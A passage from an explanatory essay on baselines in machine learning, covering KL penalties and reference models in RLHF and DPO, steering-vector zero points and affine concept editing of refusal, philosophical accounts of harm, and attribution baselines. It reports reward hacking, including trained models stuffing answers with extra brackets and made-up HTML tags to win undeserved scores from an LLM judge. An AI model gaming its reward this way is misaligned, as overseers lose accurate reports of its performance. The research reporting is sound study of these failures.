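| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action distribution, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action distribution, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | equivalent | 6.86 |
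| Occupancy, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | equivalent | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes, but some gave up most of the possible improvement. In the glucose simulator, the policies with action-distribution penalties did no better than the base policy, while the χ² occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the same χ² penalty achieved only about 11%.

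The occupancy results in the table come from counting situations and actions together. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried counting situations alone. This worked best in the pandemic simulator, but with χ² it scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than either action-distribution penalty.

KL divergence and χ² differ most for behaviour that is very rare under the base policy. If a trained chatbot is 1,000 times as likely as the base policy to give some reply, that reply counts as ln(1,000), or about 7, in the average that gives the KL divergence, but as 999 in the average that gives χ². A policy can therefore produce some nonsense under a KL penalty that it would avoid under a χ² penalty.

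Occupancy penalties are harder to use because nobody can calculate the divergence directly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

A strict enough limit on choices does also limit where they lead. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones and websites, proves this for a reference trained on recorded demonstrations. It bounds how many times more common any situation can become than it was in the recordings. If the KL divergence is at most ε in every situation, the largest such ratio rises by at most H√(2ε)/ρ over a task of H steps, where ρ is the share of the rarest recorded situation. The ratio can never exceed 1/ρ anyway, so the bound is informative only if H√(2ε) is less than 1. For a 20-step task, ε would have to be below 0.00125. This fits with another result from Laidlaw and colleagues, who prove that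 almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general.

### The reference in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

where the constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for replies that the policy makes more likely than the reference does. DPO takes pairs of replies in which one is preferred and adjusts the model so that the preferred reply has the higher implied reward.

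DPO therefore measures progress relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference assigns a probability of 1% to a good reply and 10% to a worse one, and training changes these to 2% and 5%. The implied reward is now higher for the good reply, because its probability has doubled while the other's has halved. But the trained model is still two and a half times as likely to give the worse reply as the good one.

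*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports this pattern in practice. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral model and Tulu 2, on about 64,000 pairs of replies. With β at 0.1, the Mistral model's implied reward ranked 71.8% of the validation pairs correctly, but the model gave the better reply the higher probability in only 49.5% of them. With β at 0.01, the figures were 75.1% and 60.5%.

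Loosening the anchor by lowering β also improved replies, up to a point. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with its own, the Mistral model scored 7.6 before DPO. It scored 14.0 with β at 0.1 and 16.3 at 0.01, but only 12.4 at 0.005. Tulu 2 started at 8.5 and peaked at 10.5 with β at 0.02. At 0.01 it did worse than before training, and at 0.005 its output degenerated. With a small β, training drastically changed the probabilities of a few tokens (words or word fragments). The token that ends a reply became much less likely, so replies grew longer. A penalty on the whole reply doesn't prevent such extreme changes to single tokens.

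Liu and colleagues then removed the reference, so that a reply's implied reward depended only on its probability under the model being trained. The best Mistral score fell from 16.3 to 12.8, and replies became about twice as long. With β tuned, DPO also scored higher than ORPO, another method without a reference, which scored 14.7. ORPO had earlier beaten a DPO model trained with β at 0.1.

The reference is normally a copy of the model before DPO, but it can be a stronger model. Liu and colleagues tried a newer Mistral model, which scored 20.6 on its own, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 34.4.

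| Model being trained | Before DPO | Reference: itself | Reference: newer Mistral | Reference: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family (Tulu 2 is based on Llama 2). The strongest reference didn't help the Mistral model, and using the newer Mistral model as the reference made Tulu 2 worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to be similar to the model in training, but they have no reliable way to measure that similarity.

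With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 1, up to a hundred times larger than when the model was its own reference. When the reference is a copy of the starting model, the penalty discourages change, but in these runs it may have moved the model towards the stronger reference. The Mistral model ended up scoring just below its reference, which would make sense if it had mostly learned to imitate the reference.

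### Training without an anchor

In 2025, many researchers stopped using the KL penalty when training models to reason. In this kind of training, a program usually checks the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. This is consistent with the guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues, in which no anchor is needed when the proxy matches the true reward perfectly.

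A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's earlier run from the same starting model. It needed half as many training steps. But DAPO makes several changes besides removing the KL penalty, and none of the reported tests isolates the effect of that removal.

The developers of the reasoning model Skywork-OR1 isolated the effect of the KL penalty. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning-model projects, they found that the penalty soon held the model so close to its reference that its AIME score levelled off, so they trained without it. The survey also lists two projects that kept the penalty and still improved substantially. By 2026, omitting the penalty was common enough that *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) stated the standard objective but set β, the penalty's weight,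 to zero, citing recent practice. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also set β to zero, because earlier work had found that the penalty can hurt performance when the reward is exact.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares exact and inexact rewards on the same task. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained on grade-school mathematics problems. For the exact reward, a fixed rule checked the model's answer. For the inexact reward, a small language model judged it with the correct answer in view. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

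| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one in the experiments with the rule. When the judge was used instead, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that models trained this way without the penalty filled their answers with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to give them undeservedly high scores. The smaller model's results with the judge, averaged over three runs, show a much smaller benefit from the penalty, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

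The gradient penalty, which doesn't use a reference policy, did best in every column. It penalizes the model when a small change to its parameters would change the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards tend to be narrow peaks. For example, a wrong answer in one strange format may fool the judge while similar wrong answers don't. Their proof assumes that actions vary continuously, which isn't true of text, and they acknowledge that the method could fail where a reward is wrong over a broad area. Still, the results suggest that distance from a trusted model isn't the only useful sign that a reward has become unreliable.

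Whether the reward is exact doesn't fully settle the dispute. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used rules to score answers about the layout of filmed rooms, and training easily collapsed without a penalty. Setting β to just 0.0001 prevented this. On programming problems, *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) applied the penalty only to tokens the model was already fairly certain about. The score was 26.6 without the penalty, 29.4 with a weight of 0.001 and 26.2 with 0.005.

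*GUI-Libra* rewards an agent for choosing the action in a recorded demonstration. This reward is only partly reliable, because other actions might also have worked. Without a KL penalty, the reward kept rising in training while performance on test tasks fell. A 3-billion-parameter agent completed 21.7% of a set of phone tasks when trained without a penalty, 25.2% with a penalty weight of 0.001 and 20.0% with a weight of 0.05. On recorded web tasks, however, the agent trained without a penalty chose the right action slightly more often than the one trained with a weight of 0.001 (43.8% versus 42.7%).

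A KL penalty can also fail to prevent collapse, even though researchers keep it for that purpose. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without a penalty until its score on AIME problems peaked, then continued training with a KL penalty that used this best version as the reference. With β at 0.1 or below, the AIME score improved briefly and then fell, although the model kept getting better at its training problems. With β at 1, the model stayed stable but stopped improving. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which raising β to 0.04 delayed collapse but led to much lower accuracy.

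Huang and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty averages over the trained model's replies, so it discourages adding behaviour that is unlikely under the reference but does very little to discourage dropping behaviour that the reference has. Suppose the reference uses ten methods equally often and the trained model uses only one of them. The divergence is ln(10), or about 2.3, whereas in the other direction it would be infinite. With β at 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the penalty for abandoning the other nine methods is 0.0023 points, when a correct answer might earn 1.

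This fault lies in the deviation measure, so a better reference wouldn't fix it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) lists a KL penalty with a fixed reference as a common remedy for collapse, but notes that other divergences, including KL in the opposite direction, preserve more variety in a model's solutions. Some researchers keep the usual divergence and periodically reset the reference. Huang and colleagues dropped the penalty and added one correct solution from the reference model to each group of solutions the model learned from, adjusting the training objective to account for the mixture. The model's score on new problems then kept improving over a longer run, so the reference still served as an anchor by supplying correct solutions.

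## Steering needs a zero point for behaviour

Steering edits activations inside a single model, so its baseline has to be a set of activations, whereas a KL penalty compares one whole model with another.

The usual steering vector is a difference between two averages. If r⁺ is the average activation at one layer over flattering replies and r⁻ the average over plain ones, the vector is

r = r⁺ − r⁻

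Two common ways to use it are addition and projection. Addition changes an activation v to v + αr, where α sets the strength and a negative α reduces flattery. Projection removes the part of v along r, so the activation's value in that direction becomes zero and everything at right angles to r stays the same.

The contrast set is the examples whose average we subtract to get the direction, here the plain replies. The zero point is the value along that direction at which flattery counts as absent. Addition needs only a contrast set, because it shifts every activation by the same amount wherever it started. Projection also needs a zero point. It uses the origin, where every activation is zero, which makes it zero ablation limited to one direction.

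The choice of contrast set changes what a steering vector does. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) uses political content as an example. Subtracting the average for one political side from the average for the other gives a vector that pushes the model towards the second side. Subtracting the average for neutral sentences from the average for both sides gives a vector that pushes the model towards politics in general.

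### Replacing the origin with an average

Some traits, such as fantasy in a story, have no obvious opposite to subtract. The simplest approach is then to average the activations over many fantasy stories and use the result as the steering vector. This still uses a baseline, because it amounts to subtracting the origin in place of a contrast set.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, argue that the origin is a poor choice because a model's activations aren't spread evenly around it. They sit to one side, offset in a consistent direction. An activation from a fantasy story is then roughly

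x = αf + b + noise

where f is the direction for fantasy, α is how strongly the activation expresses it, and b is the offset that all activations share. Averaging over many stories cancels the noise and leaves αf + b. The average over a sample of ordinary training text is approximately b, so subtracting it leaves only the fantasy part. They call this mean-centring.

Suppose the offset is 50 in one coordinate and fantasy adds 2 in another. The uncentred vector is (50, 2), which points almost entirely along the offset, while the centred vector is (0, 2). Jorgensen and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-2 XL when they listed the words each vector favoured most. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all had the same top five words, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports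 list included "victorious" and "triumph".

Centring also improved steering. When GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments, a centred vector computed from loving text reduced toxicity more than the uncentred vector from the same text. Another test used vectors to make GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, carry out simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without it. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

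Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, repeated five of these tasks on the same model, taking the best result over all layers and settings. Centring raised accuracy from 32% to 64% on capitals, from 19% to 34% on French and from 21% to 31% on antonyms. Accuracy on capitalising words was already 93% and rose only to 95%. Centring made little difference to their own method, which rescales activations along many directions instead of adding one vector. Even without centring, that method beat centred addition on all five tasks, so the baseline was not the main limit on addition's accuracy.

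The explanation for the gains is also incomplete. Centring helped at only some layers of GPT-J, and Jorgensen and colleagues found no sign that changes in the offset from layer to layer predicted which ones. If the offset were the whole problem, centring should help most where the offset is largest.

A vector computed as the difference between two averages doesn't need centring, because subtracting one from the other cancels their shared offset, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) notes. For a single concept, researchers still need an average to subtract, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the average activation over 100 unrelated common nouns.

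### Affine concept editing

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) make a similar case about the zero point in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. Projection treats a value of zero along r as the absence of the behaviour, but they object that typical activations are often far from the origin and that the typical level of most behaviours isn't "none". Their alternative, affine concept editing, takes the zero point from examples.

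To see how it works, start with the amount of the behaviour in an activation v, measured from the origin:

α = (r · v) / ‖r‖²

The dot product r · v multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. An activation equal to r scores 1. Now measure from some reference activation v₀ instead:

α = r · (v − v₀) / ‖r‖²

This score is zero at v₀. To set it to a value of our choice, we remove the part of v that lies along r, put back the part of v₀ that lies along r, and add the desired multiple of r. Writing proj(v) for the part of v along r, the edited activation is

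v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(v₀) + αr

It remains to choose v₀ and the length of r. Marshall and colleagues require that α = 0 should give edited activations the same average along r as examples without the behaviour. This makes proj(v₀) equal to proj(r⁻), so r⁻ can serve as the reference. They also require that α = 1 should match the examples with the behaviour. Adding r must therefore lead from r⁻ to r⁺, so r has to be the full difference r⁺ − r⁻ and not a shortened version of it. The result is

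v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr

The name "affine" comes from the constant term proj(r⁻), which a linear function would not have. Addition and projection each use only some of the terms in this formula.

Suppose the activations are one-dimensional and average 4 for plain replies and 10 for flattering ones, so r is 6. The table shows what each edit does to activations of 9 and 5.

| Edit | Starting from 9 | Starting from 5 |
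|---|---|---|
| Subtract the difference | 3 | −1 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 |
| Project out, then add the difference | 6 | 6 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 10 | 10 |

Subtraction works fairly well for the 9 but moves the 5, which already showed little flattery, far below the average for plain replies. Projection moves both activations to 0, where the model may never normally operate. Some researchers restore a behaviour by adding the difference back after projecting. Here that gives 6, which is still closer to a plain reply than to a flattering one.

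The zero point also matters for measurement. A typical plain reply has a flattery score of 4/6, or 0.67, when measured from the origin, and 0 when measured from r⁻.

### Tests on ten models

Marshall and colleagues tested affine editing on refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests, in ten open-weight models. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. They wanted a standardised edit, where the same setting produces the same behaviour whatever the prompt.

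Addition didn't achieve this, because it doesn't adjust for how inclined the model already is to refuse a particular request. With affine editing, the outcome depended more on the setting and less on the request, even in models that none of the methods could fully control.

The clearest evidence about the zero point came from a recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. Setting its activations to zero along the refusal direction made it produce a jumble of numbers and word fragments, whereas it wrote coherent text with the affine edit. At α = 0, the two edits differ only in their zero point, so the zero point must have caused the contrast, although this happened in only one model.

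The standardisation was imperfect, since the settings that worked best were slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 instead of exactly at the measured averages. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed, or that removing one direction doesn't remove everything the model represents about refusal. They chose the layer by inspecting the results, and found that a poor choice either had no effect or produced nonsense.

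Marshall and colleagues say that addition may be preferable for someone who only wants to nudge a model rather than set a behaviour to a fixed level. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, compared the two approaches using features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate activations into many features. Setting a feature to a fixed value worked worse on average than adding to it, though the results improved markedly in a larger model. The fixed values didn't come from the averages of two sets of examples, so the comparison doesn't test the affine edit directly.

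### Which average should be zero

Replacing the origin with an average still requires choosing which average to use. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) build on LEACE, an earlier method for finding the smallest change that leaves no linear relationship between the activations and a trait. They prove that projection is the best solution if the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. The general solution is affine, like the edit above, but its anchor is the average over all the examples.

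In the one-dimensional example, if plain and flattering replies are equally common, this solution moves both 9 and 5 to 7. If only one reply in ten is flattering, it moves them to 4.6. An activation of 7 no longer shows whether the reply was going to be flattering, which is what erasure is meant to achieve. But 7 is halfway between plain and flattering, so the model might still flatter. Someone who wants plain replies should use 4 instead. When Marshall and colleagues tried LEACE in preliminary experiments on refusal, it didn't improve standardisation and often made it worse.

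Using a good average can also have side effects. Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Centered Ablation* that on some models the affine correction changed many more unrelated answers than a method that removes the shared average from the direction itself.

The origin isn't completely arbitrary either, because many language models divide each activation by its length, measured from the origin, before the next layer uses it. Some steering methods therefore rotate an activation towards the desired direction without changing its length. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) develop such a method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measuring both angles and lengths from the origin. They are concerned that a change of the same size disturbs other features more in some directions than in others, so they choose the new activation with the least expected disturbance. Although the origin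 matters to the network's arithmetic, a value of zero along the flattery direction doesn't necessarily mean no flattery.

### When the contrast set contaminates the direction

Ideally, the two sets of examples differ only in the trait of interest. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that they often also differ in length, grammar or answer format, and the vector then includes those differences. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If most of the old people in the examples are men, a vector meant to make someone look older also changes their gender.

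A better zero point doesn't fix this. Suppose activations have one coordinate for flattery and another for length. Plain replies average (4, 0). The flattering examples are also long and average (10, 6), so r is (6, 6). A short, flattering reply at (9, 1) scores 0.5 on this mixed scale. The affine edit with α = 0 subtracts (3, 3) and moves the reply to (6, −2), which is still fairly flattering and shorter than a typical plain reply. With a clean direction of (6, 0), the edit would have moved it to (4, 1).

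Contamination can make steering look successful. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that accepted every conclusion it was given, even that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". They built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for failures from the average for successes. When they applied it only to problems where the right answer was "contradiction", accuracy rose from 0% to 100%.

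But on those problems, every success was an answer of "contradiction" and every failure accepted the conclusion, so the vector had captured a preference for that first answer. When Yuan and Vlachos applied it to problems the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now reported contradictions that weren't there. A direction extracted from the same contrast by another method lowered accuracy to 44.2%.

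One possible remedy is a broader baseline. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, average the activations for each of many concepts, then average those averages, so that each concept counts equally however many examples it has. The steering vector is the target concept's average minus this grand mean. On AxBench, this method worked better than an ordinary difference of means in all three models they tested.

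Subtracting the grand mean can remove what the target examples share with examples of other concepts, but not a feature that distinguishes them by accident. To test this, Xenos and colleagues built training sets for ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The steering vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). The steering score fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2.

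They then filtered the vector, keeping only directions in which the target concept's activations spread further from the grand mean than those of other concepts. The vector's similarity to the topic direction fell to 0.071, and the score rose to 0.543. Explicitly removing the topic direction gave 0.583 but requires topic labels. The filter therefore recovered most of the lost score without anyone having to identify the contaminating feature.

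It does require other concepts for comparison. In a separate test with 20 target concepts, adding five to ten others brought most of the benefit. The score was highest with 20 others and lower with 50. Xenos and colleagues attribute the decline to noise and to concepts that overlap with the target.

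## The view that no baseline is privileged

A steering vector for political content can push a model towards one side or towards politics in general, depending on the contrast set. Neither vector is wrong, because they serve different purposes. Some philosophers and researchers think the same is true of every choice of baseline. They hold that claims like "this harmed her" and "this input mattered" are incomplete until someone says what the comparison is, so two people who seem to disagree may both be right if they are using different baselines. This view goes further than asking people to state their baseline, because it denies that any baseline is correct before someone has asked a particular question.

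### Harm as a comparison between alternatives

Alastair Norcross holds that, fundamentally, no act simply harms anyone. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, explains this position before arguing against it. According to Norcross, the underlying facts are all comparisons between an act and its alternatives, and the same act can leave someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another. He thinks we can still say that an act harmed someone, but we mean that it left them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have. Which alternative is appropriate depends on the conversational context, largely on what the speakers have in mind.

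Norcross imagines that his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. People discussing his plans to invest the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him. If they are instead discussing how he treated his father, the obvious alternative is a will that cuts him out, and they can truly say that the actual will benefited him.

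Norcross also argues that no fixed baseline works. In his example, a scientist is about to torture a victim and lets a visitor take over the controls. The buttons range from 0, which would prevent all the pain, to 99, which would reduce it very slightly. The visitor presses 99. The victim suffers less than if the visitor had done nothing, or had never come, yet Norcross thinks the visitor clearly harmed the victim. If so, neither inaction nor absence can be the baseline. The case of the man who choked someone instead of dismembering him shows that what the agent would otherwise have done can't be the baseline either.

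Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, reaches a similar view from the theory of causation. He argues that causal claims contain contrasts. Socrates came to harm because he sipped hemlock rather than wine, but not because he sipped it rather than guzzling it. On Northcott's definition, a person is harmed if

1. event c, rather than c\*, causes outcome e, rather than e\*, and
2. e leaves the person worse off than e\* would have.

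Suppose two people have equally dim vision. One lost some of her sight in an accident, and the other was blind until a surgeon partly restored his. In her case, the alternative event (c\*) is an ordinary day and the alternative outcome (e\*) is full sight, so the accident harmed her. In his case, c\* is no operation and e\* is blindness, so the surgery benefited him. Northcott says there is no absolute fact about harm apart from such contrasts. But once the contrasts are fixed, whether someone was harmed is as objective as any claim about what would have happened.

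Sometimes two contrasts are equally natural. A captain and an assistant are on a balcony, waiting to shoot someone below. The captain shouts "fire!", and the target hears it, ducks and survives. The shout saved the target's life compared with the silent hand signal they had agreed on, but it did the target no good compared with no order at all, because then the assistant wouldn't have fired.

Northcott treats the period of comparison in the same way. An accident that shatters a man's legs harms him in the short term, even if surgeons later give him better ones. This offers an answer to Perry, who objected that Feinberg had no justification for ending the comparison before the crash of the flight the injured passenger missed. For Northcott, an interest in the passenger's condition that afternoon would justify ending it there.

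Norms help to select the contrast. If a friend promises to water your plants and lets them die, she has harmed you. The Queen of England didn't water them either, but nobody would say that she harmed you. Your friend was supposed to water them, so her watering them is the relevant alternative. Obligations therefore play a part in this account too, as one of the things that make an alternative relevant.

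### Eggleston's defence of plain statements

Eggleston thinks that some acts harm people regardless of what anyone is talking about. He points out that, on Norcross's account, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act harmful, and what I said was true, but the act wasn't harmful." To Eggleston this sounds false, just as a similar statement about whether the act took place in Colorado would.

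Some words change their reference with context. Two people who say "the weather here is great" and "the weather here is awful" may be in different places, and any competent speaker understands this. But people don't treat "harm" this way, so Norcross has to say that they misunderstand a word they use all the time. Eggleston finds that much harder to accept than an unusual verdict about a particular case.

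Eggleston also disputes the verdict about the buttons. He argues that pressing 99 benefited the victim slightly and was also monstrous, since pressing 0 would have been just as easy. He then reverses the case. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and Angela, who can press buttons that reduce it, presses the one that reduces it least. By Norcross's reasoning she benefited him, because he enjoyed great pleasure and she could have left him with none. Eggleston thinks she plainly took something away from him.

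In another version, the scientist adds eleven buttons to the original hundred, one that changes nothing and ten that make the pain worse. Pressing 99 now looks even more like help. Norcross could still call it a harm, but that verdict is now harder to believe. If he calls it a benefit instead, then whether the visitor harmed or helped the victim depends on buttons that nobody pressed.

These objections count against Norcross's theory of what "harm" means, but they count less against the idea that harm is a comparison, because Eggleston's own account needs a baseline too. He defends both inaction and absence as baselines and doesn't choose between them, though they can give different answers. Suppose a lifeguard throws a rope to a drowning swimmer, who survives with a broken arm. If she had stood still, everyone else would have waited for her to act and he would have drowned. If the beach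 had had no lifeguard, another swimmer would have brought him back unhurt. Throwing the rope benefited him compared with her inaction but harmed him compared with her absence. Eggleston would have to choose one of these baselines to call her act simply a harm or a benefit.

### One prediction, several questions

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) argue in *Carefully choose the baseline* that attribution is "ill-defined" without a baseline, even for the simplest model. If a model multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results, each input contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the baseline value. The seemingly obvious answer, wᵢxᵢ, is correct only for a baseline of zero.

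They trained a small neural network on 70 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. Given a map of one year's temperatures, the network had to estimate the global average temperature without the random variation of that particular simulation. For the 2022 map from a simulation it hadn't trained on, it predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction using four baselines.

| Baseline map | Prediction for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
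|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Mainly the tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |

With the zero baseline, the scores explain why the world isn't freezing, and they highlight the heat stored at low latitudes. With the 1850–1880 baseline, they show what has warmed since then, and much of the deep tropics no longer stands out. The Himalayas score positively against the past baseline and negatively against the end-of-century one. Integrated gradients and an approximation to Shapley values gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, so the differences in the table come from the baseline,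 not the method.

Mamalakis and colleagues make an exception for classifiers. They say the possible labels already supply the contrast, so a single baseline without information should be enough. This seems hasty, because black, blurred and random images are all attempts to remove information, and they gave different scores for the same label.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, changed the baseline in a system they understood completely, Lorenz-63. It has three equations for three variables, x, y and z, and its states trace a two-lobed butterfly shape. They trained a network to forecast the state a short time ahead, then used integrated gradients to score each variable's importance at thousands of points on the butterfly.

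With the average state as the baseline, the two lobes of the butterfly looked roughly alike, and no variable mattered much near the centre. With an extreme state at the far left as the baseline, importance was close to zero on the left and grew towards the centre and the right. Higgs and colleagues then used Shapley values with real states near each point as baselines, and x and y mattered most around the centre, where a small push decides which lobe the system enters next. The main change was in where the variables mattered. Higgs and colleagues write of the first two pictures, "Neither picture is wrong", and they warn that a variable can look important merely because its value is far from the baseline.

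A change of baseline can also change whether a result looks like an error. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) had a version of ChatGPT rate the risks that companies describe in their annual reports, from 0 to 10. They used Shapley values to divide each rating among the report's headings, averaging over 30 runs. They used two baselines and call both valid. An empty document shows where a company's risk comes from, and the previous year's report shows what has changed.

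Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before the bank collapsed, scored 10 against an empty document. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 of this, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risks for 0.22. For the shoe company Crocs, the baseline for the 2021 report was the 2020 report, and the total change was 5.33. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80, mostly because Crocs had taken on debt to buy another company. Economic risks contributed −0.70, as the effects of the pandemic eased.

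Chen and Guo say elsewhere that a negative score for a risk heading would be unreasonable, since text describing a risk shouldn't make a company look safer. That is true when the baseline is an empty document, but when it is last year's report, a score of −0.70 means that this risk has fallen. They never used both baselines on the same report, and they gave ChatGPT different instructions for each. The study therefore illustrates two questions but doesn't measure how much the answer depends on the baseline.

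### What averaging over baselines does

If no baseline is privileged, one response is to use many and average the results. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest doing this with random-baseline Shapley values when no single baseline is compelling.

Averaging over a collection of photos can give black pixels some credit, but someone still has to choose the collection. In the lender example, income scored ¾ against an even mixture of two groups of reference applicants. It would score 0.55 if nine in ten came from the group rated 0 for both income and credit history, and 0.95 if only one in ten did. The lender still has to decide whether to compare an applicant with everyone who applied or only with those who got a loan.

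Deciding how common each value of each feature should be still doesn't determine the scores, which also depend on how the values are combined in the baselines. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the baselines are (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, the average baseline output is 0.5. That leaves 0.5 to divide between the inputs, so each scores 0.25. If each input is still 0 half the time, but independently of the other, the average baseline output falls to 0.25 and each input scores 0.375.

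An average over baselines can also correspond to a comparison that nobody wanted to make. In the climate example, an even mixture of the 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 baselines would leave a difference of −0.65°C to explain. The regions that warmed the most would get positive scores from one baseline and negative scores from the other, and these would partly cancel.

KL penalties can use several reference models in the same spirit. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, solve this problem exactly. Training maximizes

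E[r(y)] − β Σᵢ αᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π₁, π₂ and so on are the references, and their weights αᵢ add up to 1. Written out, the weighted sum of divergences is

Σ π(y) × [ln π(y) − Σᵢ αᵢ ln πᵢ(y)]

A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, here the product of every πᵢ(y) raised to the power αᵢ. Let F be the sum of this product over all replies. Dividing the product by F gives an ordinary probability distribution, G, and the weighted sum becomes

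KL(π ‖ G) − ln F

F doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is the same as with G as the only reference:

π\*(y) = G(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Using several references is therefore equivalent to using their weighted geometric mean as a single reference. Aminian and colleagues also solve the problem with the KL divergence reversed, and there the equivalent single reference is the ordinary weighted average.

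Suppose one reference answers a borderline request with probability 0.9 and otherwise refuses, while a more cautious one answers it with probability 0.01. The table shows how often the combined reference would answer before any reward is applied.

| Weight on the less cautious model | Usual KL direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 19% |

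The weights, which are an input to the mathematics, determine whether the combined reference usually answers or almost never does. Even with equal weights, the result depends on the kind of average. An approximation from earlier work uses a harmonic mean, which would give about 10%.

With KL in the usual direction, a reply that has zero probability under any one reference also has zero probability under G, however likely it is under the others. In the opposite direction, a reply needs support from only one reference. With random-baseline Shapley values, no single baseline can rule out a result this way, because each contributes only its share of the average. A designer who averages therefore chooses a distribution or a set of weights instead of a single point, and for KL penalties also chooses a divergence. That can be an improvement if the distribution is the right comparison, as when an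 applicant wants to know how they differ from people who got a loan.

### A system in training needs one objective
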